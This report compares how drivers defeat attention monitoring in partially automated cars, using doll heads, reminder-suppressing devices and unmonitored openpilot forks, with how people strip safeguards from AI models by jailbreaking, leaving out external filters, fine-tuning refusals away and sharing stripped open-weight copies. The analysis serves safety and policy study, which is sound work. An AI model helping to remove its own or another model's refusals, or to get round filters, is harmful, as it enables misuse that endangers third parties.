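# What user circumvention of driver monitoring teaches about stripping AI safeguards

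## Driver monitoring and AI model safeguards: what each is meant to do

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to detect whether a driver is paying attention. If not, it warns the driver, slows the car or locks a feature. Carmakers fit it to cars that steer and control their own speed but still need a person watching the road. Some owners dislike the warnings and find ways around them. AI developers have a roughly similar problem. They train their models to decline harmful requests, but some developers then publish the models for anyone to download, and a user with enough skill can train the refusals out.

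In both cases, the safeguard is part of something in the user's possession. The car problem has the longer history. American investigators first examined a fatal crash involving such a car in 2016, and regulators and carmakers have argued about inattentive drivers since then. This report examines what that experience can teach about AI models.

### Partial automation and its driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, called partial automation, software steers and controls speed at the same time, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Most Level 2 systems combine adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows behind other traffic, with lane centering, which continuously adjusts the steering to keep the car in the middle of its lane.

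The driver has to watch the road because the software misses some hazards. Above 65 mph, for example, the adaptive cruise control in Ford's BlueCruise does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake a distant sign or overpass for a stopped car, and braking hard for no reason endangers surrounding traffic. So at highway speed the driver is largely responsible for avoiding a stationary car in the lane, with automatic emergency braking as an unreliable backup.

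In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. Three people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no sign that either driver or either car had braked or steered before impact. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) attributes both crashes partly to drivers who relied too much on the automation, though the Philadelphia driver was also drunk and speeding through a work zone.

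Overreliance is hard to avoid because people are bad at supervising machines. NTSB reviews decades of research from several industries showing that people's attention drifts when they do this. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), an international rule for Level 2 systems developed through the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), warns that the better a system performs, the more its driver will trust it and the less closely the driver will supervise it. In a survey that NTSB cites, the share of owners comfortable treating their partial automation as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for one manufacturer to 52% for another.

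So far, partial automation doesn't seem to offset this risk by preventing other crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared cars that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, and found no lower crash rate in the cars with partial automation. IIHS describes the technology as a convenience feature on its *partial automation safeguards* page. Driver monitoring is therefore meant to contain a risk that the convenience feature itself creates.

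### Checking attention

Carmakers monitor drivers in two main ways. The older method uses a sensor that measures turning force on the steering wheel. Hands resting on a wheel tend to turn it slightly, so the software treats a small force as evidence that the driver's hands are on the wheel, and hands on the wheel as evidence that the driver is paying attention, though either inference can be wrong. Before the 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, a Tesla steered itself for 37 minutes of the trip and detected force from the driver for 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB has pressed carmakers since 2017 to find something better than steering force alone.

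The newer method uses a camera that faces the driver. Software estimates where the eyes and head are pointing and sorts the result into zones, such as the windshield, the instrument panel or the footwell. In the Ford cars, only looking toward the windshield counts as attentive. Gaze is a much closer measure of attention than force on the wheel, and many cars now use both. Ford checks gaze and steering force when the driver must keep hands on the wheel, and gaze alone in hands-free mode. Tesla relies mainly on its cabin camera. According to the owner's manual page for *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla's most capable partial automation feature, the car asks for slight force on the wheel when the camera can't clearly see the driver's hands and arms.

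A camera can record a driver's face but cannot directly show whether the driver is paying attention. In the San Antonio crash, the software rated the driver attentive until impact, although he had spent most of the last seconds looking at the car's central screen. The UN regulation requires systems to monitor both hands and eyes, and states that the technology cannot yet directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged.

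When the software classifies the driver as inattentive, it issues escalating warnings. The first is an attention reminder, which owners often call a "nag." It is a message on the display, perhaps with a chime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car adds louder sounds or a vibration. The UN regulation then requires the car to signal the driver to take over the controls and, if the driver still does not respond, to stop. A driver who lets this happen more than once loses the feature until the next time the car starts. Tesla also suspends the feature for a week after five trips on which the driver ignores the warnings until the system shuts off, and it can permanently ban a driver for using a device designed to circumvent the attention check.

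These sequences vary a good deal in practice. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports tests of 14 systems against a fixed yardstick:

- two kinds of alert within 10 seconds of the driver's attention leaving the road
- a third kind, or the start of an emergency slowdown, before 20 seconds
- a slowdown within 35 seconds in any case, with a call for help and no restarting the automation on that drive

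Eleven of the 14 earned a rating of "poor", two "marginal" and one "acceptable". Three took no emergency action when the test driver ignored every warning. The tested cars date from 2024 or earlier, and manufacturers have since changed some of the software, so the ratings are better evidence of how loosely the industry interpreted the task than of how new cars behave today.

Legal requirements also differ by jurisdiction. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024, and the requirement covers all new cars from July 2026. The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring, and the NTSB wants the federal road safety regulator to require systems that meet specific minimum standards. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), an entry in a tracker of vehicle rules, lists an April 2026 proposal to strengthen the UN regulation's monitoring and warning requirements.

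### Weights, refusals and filters

The AI models discussed here are mostly language models, which take in text and produce text. A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine its output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

Developers set these weights in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights over trillions of fragments of text until the model predicts text well. The model acquires most of its knowledge in this stage. Next comes fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training that shapes how the model responds. Developers supply examples of good answers, or have people rate the model's answers, and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely.

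Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to politely decline harmful requests, such as a request for help building a weapon. Developers also search for phrasings that get past the refusals and train the model on those. The training makes harmful answers unlikely, but the knowledge needed to produce them, which the model learned in pretraining, usually remains in the weights.

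The refusal is fragile because it comes from fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning can remove it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the work laborious. So far it has not been very laborious. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early result in which researchers undid the safety training of a large version of Meta's Llama 2 with less than $200 of computing. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also sometimes weakens a model's refusals by accident.

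External filters, a second layer of safeguards, are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block whatever looks dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), rates them as very effective against both accidents and misuse, though they require extra computing and have some weakness against deliberate attack. But a person running the weights on their own machine can leave the filter out, which takes no retraining and very little skill. Developers do sometimes publish filters alongside their weights, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* defends the practice because the filters still protect people who mean no harm, stop unsophisticated misuse, and can be built into other firms' products.

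### Open and closed access

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Many people loosely call these models "open source", though most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code private. A closed model stays on its company's servers, and users access it through an app or a programming interface. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them the weights.

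A company that keeps its model closed controls access to the weights, so it can filter every request, look for patterns of abuse, close accounts and repair mistakes. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that year. Casper and colleagues put that model's downloads at more than 3 million a month from one hosting site alone. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but it cannot reach the copies people already have.

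Even so, developers have good reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can inspect an open model properly, a hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt one to their needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open models only several months behind the leading closed ones.

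Refusal training is shallow in both open-weight and closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers have stripped the safety training from a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, for less than a dollar. It argues that limits on publishing weights don't fix this deeper weakness. The argument is less persuasive about access, because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data, test the result, and shut down the service or the customer's account. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once someone has downloaded the weights.

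### How alike are they?

A few parts of the comparison look close, most obviously that the user possesses the system. Owners can experiment on a car in their garage, and users on model weights on their disk, for as long as they like with nobody watching. One driving system, openpilot, is even public software that anyone may modify. It includes driver monitoring, and its maker, comma.ai, states on its *Safety* page that modified copies must not weaken that monitoring.

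Both safeguards also inconvenience ordinary users. In one study of real driving that NTSB cites, people using systems that required hands on the wheel got a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at highway speed. An AI model trained to decline questions about weaknesses in a country's defences against biological attack refuses students and officials as well as attackers. So in both fields, some people with no bad intent would like the safeguard gone.

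Few users need to work out how to remove a safeguard if someone else has already done it and shared the result online. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Modified versions of openpilot also have users, and the warnings about devices in Tesla's manual suggest that Tesla owners have had ready-made help too.

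Other parts of the comparison look doubtful, starting with what the safeguards are for. Driver monitoring makes up for the limits of the car's automation, and would be unnecessary if the automation became good enough to work without an attentive driver. Refusal training keeps a model from using some of its abilities, and the case for it gets stronger as models improve.

The two kinds of safeguards are also meant to stop different people. A driver who evades the reminders presumably does not want a crash, and would be in the car if one happened. The person who most worries AI developers wants the harmful output and expects somebody else to suffer for it. Evidence about how bored or irritated drivers behave may be a poor guide to such people, even if it is a good guide to the much larger number who only find refusals annoying.

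A physical device that defeats driver monitoring works on one car, and the next owner needs another device, whereas one person can strip a model's safeguards and give copies to everyone. Car owners need no comparable resources, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise just to run and fine-tune, which for now concentrates the risk among people with resources.

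Finally, the carmaker may still have some control over the car after selling it. Tesla can suspend a driver's access to the feature or ban the driver outright, and it can send the car new software. In that respect, a connected car is more like a model on a company's servers than one that somebody has downloaded.

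## What counts as circumvention

Circumvention means deliberately escaping a product's safeguard while keeping the product's function. A car owner who silences the attention reminders and keeps using the automation is circumventing the driver monitoring. Going back to steering out of annoyance with the reminders doesn't count, because the owner gives up the automation too. With a language model, the function is the ability to answer, and the safeguard is a refusal or a filter.

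Many changes to a product fall outside this definition. People who modify openpilot kept asking comma.ai which changes were acceptable, and the company answered in a blog post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*. According to the post, they may change the neural networks, the display and the sensors, because openpilot's basic protections don't depend on those. They should not change the driver monitoring or the code that limits what the software can make the car do. However, openpilot checks both the driver's face and hands, and a modified version may drop one of these checks but not both.

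Users circumvent safeguards in roughly four ways, and each has a counterpart among AI models:

| What the user does | In a car | With an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the check without meeting its purpose | Glances at the road only to stop a warning | Words a prompt so that the model doesn't refuse |
| Deceives the sensor | Shows the camera a doll's head | Runs the model without its external filter |
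| Alters the product | Adds a device that suppresses the reminders | Changes the weights |
| Replaces the product | Installs driving software that lacks monitoring | Downloads a copy that someone else has changed |

Some of these pairs are much closer than others.

### Meeting the check without meeting its purpose

The monitor in Ford's BlueCruise warned drivers who looked away from the road for too long, but a brief glance back restarted its countdown. The NTSB concluded that this made the monitor ineffective against drivers who repeatedly look away. In the San Antonio crash, the driver looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds and got only two warnings. His final glances at the road restarted the countdown but were too short for him to notice a stationary car.

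A driver who has learned that a glance stops the warnings, and looks up only to stop them, satisfies the check without serving its purpose. The NTSB blames distraction and overreliance in the San Antonio driver's case, and doesn't accuse the driver of looking up just to stop the warnings.

The counterpart for models is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its refusal training should have blocked. Casper and colleagues note that jailbreaks can work on both open and closed models. Like the glancing driver, the user leaves the product as it is, uses the ordinary controls, and exploits a gap between what the safeguard can recognize and what the maker cares about.

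The comparison between a driver's glance and a jailbreak is still fairly loose. A glance is real evidence of attention, though not much, while many jailbreaks rely on a false story about who is asking or why, which is more like deceiving a sensor. A closer match for the glance would be a user who asks an honest question but keeps quiet about what the answer is for.

### Deceiving the sensor

In June 2026, several outlets reported that some Tesla owners in China were fooling the cabin camera with miniature doll heads, some modelled on celebrities. Electrek's *Tesla’s self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads* (2026) puts the price at $20 to $50. Sellers called the heads "travel companions" or "dashboard decorations", but buyers said in reviews that they wanted to look at their phones, eat or nap while the car drove. Some sellers also offered small screens that showed blinking eyes.

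The camera and its software keep working when a driver uses a doll head. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla Owners Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Full Self-Driving*, the doll makes the system register the driver as attentive, so the reminders stop. Steering-wheel weights fooled the older force sensors in the same way.

It is less clear how well the dolls work. Carscoops' *A $10 Ronaldo Doll Head Is Fooling Tesla* repeats the best-known account, in which an owner told Wired that he drove for roughly 30 minutes on Autopilot, Tesla's more basic partial automation feature, without a distraction warning. Much of the coverage relies on the Wired article and some social media videos, so it is decent evidence that the trick can work but doesn't reliably show how many people use it. Fewer cars may also have had a camera check to defeat than the headlines implied. Hilotin's *Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built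 Model 3 and Y EVs* reports that the August 2026 recall was meant to add in-cabin driver monitoring, which suggests that many Teslas in China had no full camera check in June.

Leaving out a model's external filter resembles using the doll to fool the camera check. Both take little skill, and neither requires changing the driving software or the model, because the camera check and the filter are separate from them.

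A driver who uses a doll has to fool the monitor, which keeps running and issues reminders whenever it doesn't detect an attentive driver. A user of open weights can leave the filter out, because the model runs just as well without one. The doll is a better comparison for closed models, where filtering happens on the company's servers and a user has to disguise text to get it past the filter.

### Altering the product

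Some devices connect to the network that carries messages between a car's electronic control units. Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* describes third-party devices that suppress Tesla's attention reminders, and groups them with the modules that unlock Full Self-Driving abroad as unauthorized hardware. Because the reminders don't appear, the owner no longer has to show attention or fake it.

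Changing a model's weights is a close counterpart. In both cases the user alters the product itself, somebody has to understand how it works, and the change lasts without further effort. Once a person has fine-tuned the refusals away, they can ask their next question directly, whereas a jailbreak may require finding a new prompt for it.

The main difference is that driver monitoring is easier to isolate than a model's refusals. Monitoring and steering are separate functions in a car, so a device can interfere with the monitoring without affecting the steering. A model's refusals and its knowledge share the same weights, so fine-tuning meant to remove the refusals can also damage the model's abilities. The refusals can also be damaged by accident when someone fine-tunes the model to improve its abilities.

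### Replacing the product

A fork is a separately maintained, modified copy of open-source software. Because openpilot's code is public, anyone can publish a fork with the driver monitoring weakened or removed, and an owner can install it without changing any code. comma.ai prohibits such forks and threatens, on its *Safety* page, to ban them and their users from its servers.

Most of the changes in a fork have nothing to do with escaping safeguards. The developers of one fork, sunnypilot, have adopted comma.ai's policy. sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications* lists any reduction in driver monitoring as a violation and warns that offenders will lose access to both projects' channels. So installing a fork is circumvention only if the fork lacks the safeguard and the owner chose it for that reason.

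This is the closest of the four pairs. A stripped model is an open-weight model that someone has changed so that it no longer refuses. It reaches its users in much the same way as a fork without monitoring. One person does the technical work, and everyone else picks a version from a list. The person who downloads it hasn't tampered with anything in the ordinary sense, because they run the file exactly as they found it.

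A fork still needs a compatible car and a device to run on, while a stripped model needs only a computer that could run the original. Responsibility for openpilot is also easier to assign. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution in several countries, which makes it hard to tell who is accountable for a harm.

### Hard cases

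The definition requires a deliberate act, so a driver hasn't circumvented a weak monitor just because it does not detect their distraction. In the Philadelphia crash, the software recorded the driver as looking toward the windshield for the last five seconds. The NTSB thinks she was probably distracted by her phone, and found that the monitor could not distinguish between watching the road and looking at an object in the same line of sight. If she had deliberately positioned the phone there to avoid a warning, that would have been circumvention, but the recorded gaze data would have looked the same.

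A ban on circumvention is limited because nobody can read intent from gaze data. A better monitor can detect repeated short glances away from the road whether the driver is absent-minded or deliberately evading it. Euro NCAP, the European program that rates new cars for safety, requires this capability for its top rating.

Regional unlocks, which switch on a driving feature in a country where regulators haven't approved it, are harder to classify. They are possible in Teslas because the company builds the same computer into every car and keeps the feature off with a software lock, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers*. In October 2026, Seoul police referred 80 people to prosecutors over unlocks of Full Self-Driving and seized 21 devices, according to Seoul Shinmun's *테슬라 ‘FSD’ 비인가 장치에 불법 제작까지…80명 무더기 송치* (2026).

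An unlock of this kind bypasses a legal restriction but leaves the attention check running, including the camera and warnings. The restriction has a safety purpose, since approval lets a regulator examine a feature before people use it on local roads. But the 80 Korean cases are not 80 defeated attention checks. The nearest equivalent for models would be running a model, with its refusals intact, in a country that had banned it.

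Sometimes the maker weakens the safeguard. In July 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered Tesla to explain a setting it had included in software on customers' cars. The setting let drivers use Autopilot for extended periods without a prompt to apply force to the wheel. NHTSA (2023) worried that more drivers would try to activate it now that the public knew about it.

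Tesla's decision to include the setting raises questions about a maker's duties, but it wasn't circumvention. An owner who finds the setting and turns it on to stop the prompts is circumventing the monitor, even though Tesla made the setting, unless Tesla invited them to use it. Likewise, a developer that publishes a model with few refusals hasn't circumvented anything, and neither have the people who use the model as published.

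A researcher who removes a model's refusals to study it meets the definition, because the act is deliberate and the model keeps its abilities. This is not a criticism of the researcher. Casper and colleagues argue that developers can't judge the risk of an open-weight model without testing what happens when people tamper with it. The NTSB did something comparable when it had a test driver look at a phone to see how Ford's monitor would classify the gaze. What the researcher does with the result matters more. A stripped model affects nobody else while it stays in the lab, but once the researcher uploads it, anyone who wants a model without refusals can get it, whatever the original purpose.

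Weakening a safeguard by accident isn't circumvention. This applies to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents and weakens the refusals without noticing, even though the model may end up as compliant as one that somebody stripped on purpose. The case is different if the company discovers the change and keeps the model because of it.

comma.ai has a sensible way of handling the equivalent problem. Anyone whose fork touches the code that limits steering and braking must keep the full set of safety tests, add new ones where the changes call for them, and pass them all. The tests catch careless changes as well as deliberate ones, and nobody has to ask what the programmer meant. Someone who fine-tunes a model could likewise test its refusals again before publishing it.

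The definition is also hard to apply when users add harmful capabilities to a model, which Casper and colleagues distinguish from removing its safeguards. Modified open-weight image models, for example, have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Teaching a model something it never knew is not circumvention as defined, since there was no existing function to keep. But some developers now filter dangerous biology out of the pretraining data, so the gap in the model's knowledge is itself the safeguard. A user who deliberately fills that gap has defeated the safeguard, which seems to be circumvention too.

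### Skill, copying and visibility

These methods differ in three practical ways, starting with the skill they require. Anyone can glance at the road or buy a doll. Building a device for the car's internal network takes some engineering, but only one person has to do it. Some of the Korean suspects bought ready-made units from abroad, while an IT worker built one using public online information. The skill needed to get around an AI model's safeguards also varies. Anyone who can run a model can easily leave out a filter or download a stripped copy, while fine-tuning takes more knowledge and jailbreaking takes patience.

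The methods also differ in how easy they are to copy. Dolls and network devices have to be made one at a time, even if the design is free to share. Forks spread as easily as stripped models do, and so do jailbreaks, which are only text. The developer of a closed model can respond to a jailbreak by retraining the model or adding a filter. On a downloaded model, a jailbreak that works today will keep working for as long as somebody keeps the model file.

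The maker's ability to detect circumvention varies most. The monitor registers both a calculated glance and a convincing doll as an attentive driver, so its output doesn't help the maker detect either. Network devices are easier to find. Electrek reports that Tesla checks vehicle logs for abnormal behavior, identifies cars with unlock devices and disables Full Self-Driving remotely. Some of the Korean suspects reportedly traded tips on hiding those logs. A maker may also choose not to look closely. Electrek alleges that Tesla promoted videos by an influencer who appeared to be using a device that suppressed the reminders.

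Developers of open-weight models are in almost the opposite position from Tesla, which can catch an owner using a device but may never learn who made it. A developer can often find a stripped copy of its model and the account that posted it, because people who publish stripped models usually put them on public hosting sites under searchable names. But it will know almost nothing about the people who downloaded the copy. It receives no logs and can't see anyone running a model on their own computer, whichever method they use.

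## When a check measures a stand-in for safety

A doll's head can fool a cabin camera because the camera, like the older force sensor, measures only a stand-in for attention. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) write in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no technology on the market can tell what a driver is thinking.

A check that measures a stand-in for attention can pass an inattentive driver or fail an attentive one. It may also get worse with use. The reminders stop when drivers produce the right sign, even if they aren't paying attention, so drivers get steady practice at producing it. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: once people have a reason to hit a measure, it becomes a poor guide to what it used to track.

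In two studies on real roads, IIHS and the AgeLab, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lent volunteers cars fitted with cameras and recorded how their behavior changed over a month.

### Hands on the wheel, attention elsewhere

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) followed 29 Boston-area drivers who each had a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's partial automation, Pilot Assist, required hands on the wheel and checked for them with a force sensor. The researchers reviewed video of highway driving and marked when drivers were doing something that takes both eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone. They compared Pilot Assist with manual driving, and the first two weeks with the last two.

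Volvo changed the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which kept lane centering working on more stretches of road. Group C drove after the second, which made the hands-on-wheel reminders more insistent. Each cell below gives the figure for weeks one and two, then for weeks three and four.

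| Group | Distracted, driving manually | Distracted, using Pilot Assist | Both hands off the wheel, using Pilot Assist | Hours using Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1%, 16.8% | 5.7%, 18.8% | 0.5%, 6.2% | 1.6, 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8%, 9.6% | 7.4%, 24.7% | 0.1%, 0.0% | 2.4, 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2%, 18.7% | 31.8%, 33.7% | 1.5%, 2.0% | 18.0, 7.9 |

IIHS's summary of both studies, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), reports that all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. But in the full results for the first two weeks, groups A and B were less distracted with the system on. They were more distracted with it on than off only in the second half of the month, and those figures come from about an hour of driving in one group and just over half an hour in the other.

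Group C has far more data, and its drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time with Pilot Assist from the start. Even in this group, the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving is statistically clear only in the first two weeks, partly because the drivers also became more distracted when driving manually.

Group C, which got the more insistent reminders, was the most distracted, but this doesn't show that the reminders failed. The researchers had also sought out people who did a lot of highway driving for group C, and had emphasized the system's benefits in training them, while the earlier groups had heard about its limits. Reagan told IIHS that the team couldn't say for sure that the software explained the differences.

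The hands-off column matters most for the stand-in problem, because it shows that a perfect hand sensor would have found almost nothing wrong with group C, or with group B in its last two weeks. Drivers in group C were busy with something else for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist, but took both hands off the wheel for at most 2% of it. Drivers in group B were distracted for a quarter of the time in those two weeks and never took both hands off the wheel.

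However, "distracted" here includes just holding a phone, which was group C's most common distraction, and a driver holding a phone may still be watching the road. The researchers also counted steering with a leg or knee as hands on the wheel.

The size of the hands-off increase for group A also depends on the source. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) first covered these ten drivers, and IIHS later corrected it after finding errors in the video coding. In the corrected version, the drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month of Pilot Assist as at the beginning. In the newer analysis by Reagan and colleagues, the odds rose about tenfold over the month, and the ratio of roughly 17 is between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the second half. Either way, hands-off driving went from very rare to fairly rare.

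### Learning the check

The Volvo study shows that drivers can satisfy a stand-in for safety without being safe. It doesn't show drivers learning to exploit that gap. Mueller and colleagues looked for such learning in their Tesla study.

The researchers gave 14 people a 2020 Model 3 for a month. None of them had used partial automation before, and each got about 90 minutes of training. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by the force on the steering wheel. The cars had cabin cameras, but Tesla didn't yet use them for this. When the sensor detected too little force, the central screen showed a silent message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, the car added sounds, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

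The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 alerts, the source of the NTSB's figure of one warning every 3.2 miles. They ended 98% of the alerts at the first, silent stage. Seventy-two escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles of Autopilot driving, an increase of 26%. Escalations fell from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles, a drop of 64%. (The raw counts, which ignore mileage, rose by 39% and fell by 76%.)

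One rate rose while the other fell, which fits drivers who have learned how inattentive they can be before the system responds in a way they dislike. Both rates should have risen if the drivers had simply grown careless, and fallen if they had grown more attentive.

The video supports that reading. In the periods around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month. The shares of time spent looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by nine points. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took as long to put one back in week four as in week one, but they let go again about a second sooner after the reminder ended.

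The force sensor also often failed to detect hands that were on the wheel. In about half of the first-stage reminders, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough. The same was true at the start of eight of the nine lockout sequences in which the video showed the driver's hands. The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 56% of the time during it, because many looked over at the screen where the message appeared.

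IIHS's president, David Harkey, said in the institute's summary that if you train people to think paying attention means nudging the wheel, they will nudge the wheel. Mueller and colleagues are more hopeful. Their drivers learned quickly, with lockouts falling from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, so a check that measured attention more directly might teach drivers to pay more attention. They suggest that cars could escalate sooner with drivers whose attention keeps drifting, though they haven't tested this.

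The evidence that escalations fell is weaker than the headline number makes it seem. The count went from 38 to nine, small enough numbers for a few people to create a trend, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Given the statistical uncertainty, the drop could be anywhere from 23% to 83%. The evidence that first-stage reminders rose is stronger, with an estimated increase of between 15% and 38%.

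Other limits apply to both. Tesla updated its software during the study, and the volunteers were getting used to the car as well as to Autopilot. About a third of the first-stage reminders had no usable record of where the driver was looking, often because of darkness or sunglasses. The researchers examined behavior only around the alerts, so they can't say whether drivers became less attentive over whole trips. They also didn't measure crashes, so they can't say whether many short lapses are safer than a few long ones.

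### Two crashes without a defeat device

In both Ford crashes, the software rated the driver attentive until impact, even though it used a camera aimed at the eyes, which should work better than a force sensor.

In the last five seconds, the San Antonio driver looked at the road for a total of one second, spread over three glances, yet the software's confidence that he was attentive ranged from medium to high. Each of his looks at the screen lasted less than two seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends for in-car displays, so none was alarming by itself. The NTSB argues that only the pattern revealed his distraction. Euro NCAP's current protocol, written after Ford built this car, calls for monitors to detect a total of 10 seconds of looking away within any 30. This driver had well exceeded that limit.

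About two weeks after the crash, he told Ford's representatives that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, and he may have believed it.

In Philadelphia, the software's rating had high confidence, although the driver was probably looking at her phone. In the NTSB's later test, the software labelled every look at a phone as a look at the windshield, but when the test driver looked just below the windshield, it nearly always placed his gaze correctly. So the gaze tracking worked well enough, and the weak step was inferring that a driver whose eyes were toward the windshield was watching the road.

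The monitor also could not detect that she was drunk. According to the NTSB, Ford designed it to detect only distraction. Ford's separate drowsiness feature relies on detecting irregular steering, so it works only while the driver is steering. A drunk or sleepy driver in hands-free mode can pass the gaze check by facing forward with open eyes.

Neither driver needed a defeat device. In the last half minute before the crashes, the San Antonio driver got two alerts and the Philadelphia driver got one. A device could have silenced all three, but the drivers ended them by looking up. Neither got an alert in the final five seconds. A better monitor might not have saved anyone, given everything else that went wrong, though the NTSB has asked Ford to build one. But the crashes do show that a count of devices sold or seized would miss a large part of the problem, because it leaves out every inattentive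 driver who passes the monitor without a device.

### Refusal and capability

People often assess a language model much as a driver monitoring system checks a driver, by measuring something easy to observe in place of what matters. They care whether the model could help somebody do serious harm, but it is easier to observe whether it refuses when asked. So they use the share of harmful test requests it refuses as a stand-in for its safety.

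For open-weight models, the argument that this stand-in misleads goes roughly as follows:

1. Refusal training leaves most of a model's dangerous knowledge and skills in the weights.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals without doing much damage to the rest.
3. So a model's refusals are poor evidence of what it could do for someone determined to misuse it.

It is fairly certain that the knowledge stays in the weights, except in models whose developers filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data. The qualifier "without doing much damage" is less certain.

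The comparison with cars is imperfect even if all of this holds. A glance at the road is only evidence of attention, whereas a refusal from an unmodified model is both a sign of safety and a working barrier, because it withholds the answer. Refusal becomes a bad stand-in for safety when people treat it as a fixed property of weights that a stranger can change.

A driver who nudges the wheel and looks away again makes the monitor register attention that isn't there. Someone who strips a model doesn't need to trick it, because the refusals are gone. But the good refusal scores published at release can still mislead regulators, customers and journalists who assumed they would last.

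### Does a stripped model lose ability?

The argument would fail if removing the refusals ruined the model, because the stripped copy would answer every request but do it badly. A direct test would compare one model's performance on dangerous tasks before and after its refusals are removed.

Some indirect evidence comes from research on false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request. The sample answers used in refusal training may contain a statement of refusal, an explanation, or both. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on different versions of these answers, including some with only the explanation. The version used made a negligible difference to scores on six standard tests of factual knowledge, common sense, grade-school arithmetic and similar skills.

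This suggests that a model's tendency to refuse is largely separable from its general ability, as the argument requires. But the researchers wanted to make models refuse fewer harmless requests, and they varied the safety training rather than removing safeguards from a finished model. A test of arithmetic is also a weak guide to skill in biology or hacking.

OpenAI ran a more aggressive experiment before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as attackers and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they rewarded it for success on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking puzzles. The trained model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time.

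OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company tested altered versions because people who download the weights might enhance the model's harmful capabilities. Even after OpenAI altered the larger model with its own training tools, it didn't reach "High", the level of dangerous capability at which the company's policy requires stronger safeguards. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well.

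This experiment also doesn't show how much ability a model loses when its safeguards are stripped, because the researchers were adding skill at the same time. It does show that an attacker can do more than remove refusals. If stripping reduces a model's ability, further training may restore some of it, so a modest loss offers little protection.

It also shows a developer testing more than the stand-in. The case for releasing gpt-oss depended partly on the altered model being too weak to cross OpenAI's threshold, which good refusals couldn't have shown. But the finding applies to one model in August 2025, and open-weight models have become much more capable since. It may not stay true even for gpt-oss, because the weights are still available and training methods keep improving.

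Capability tests also use stand-ins, such as hacking puzzles for real break-ins and biology tasks for building a weapon. Moving from refusal scores to capability scores is a bit like moving from measuring a driver's steering force to tracking their gaze. The new measure is closer to what people care about, but it can still be wrong in ways that nobody notices until later.

A model carefully stripped of its safeguards seems likely to keep most of its ability. The evidence for this is indirect, and the loss could well be larger for some models and methods than for others.

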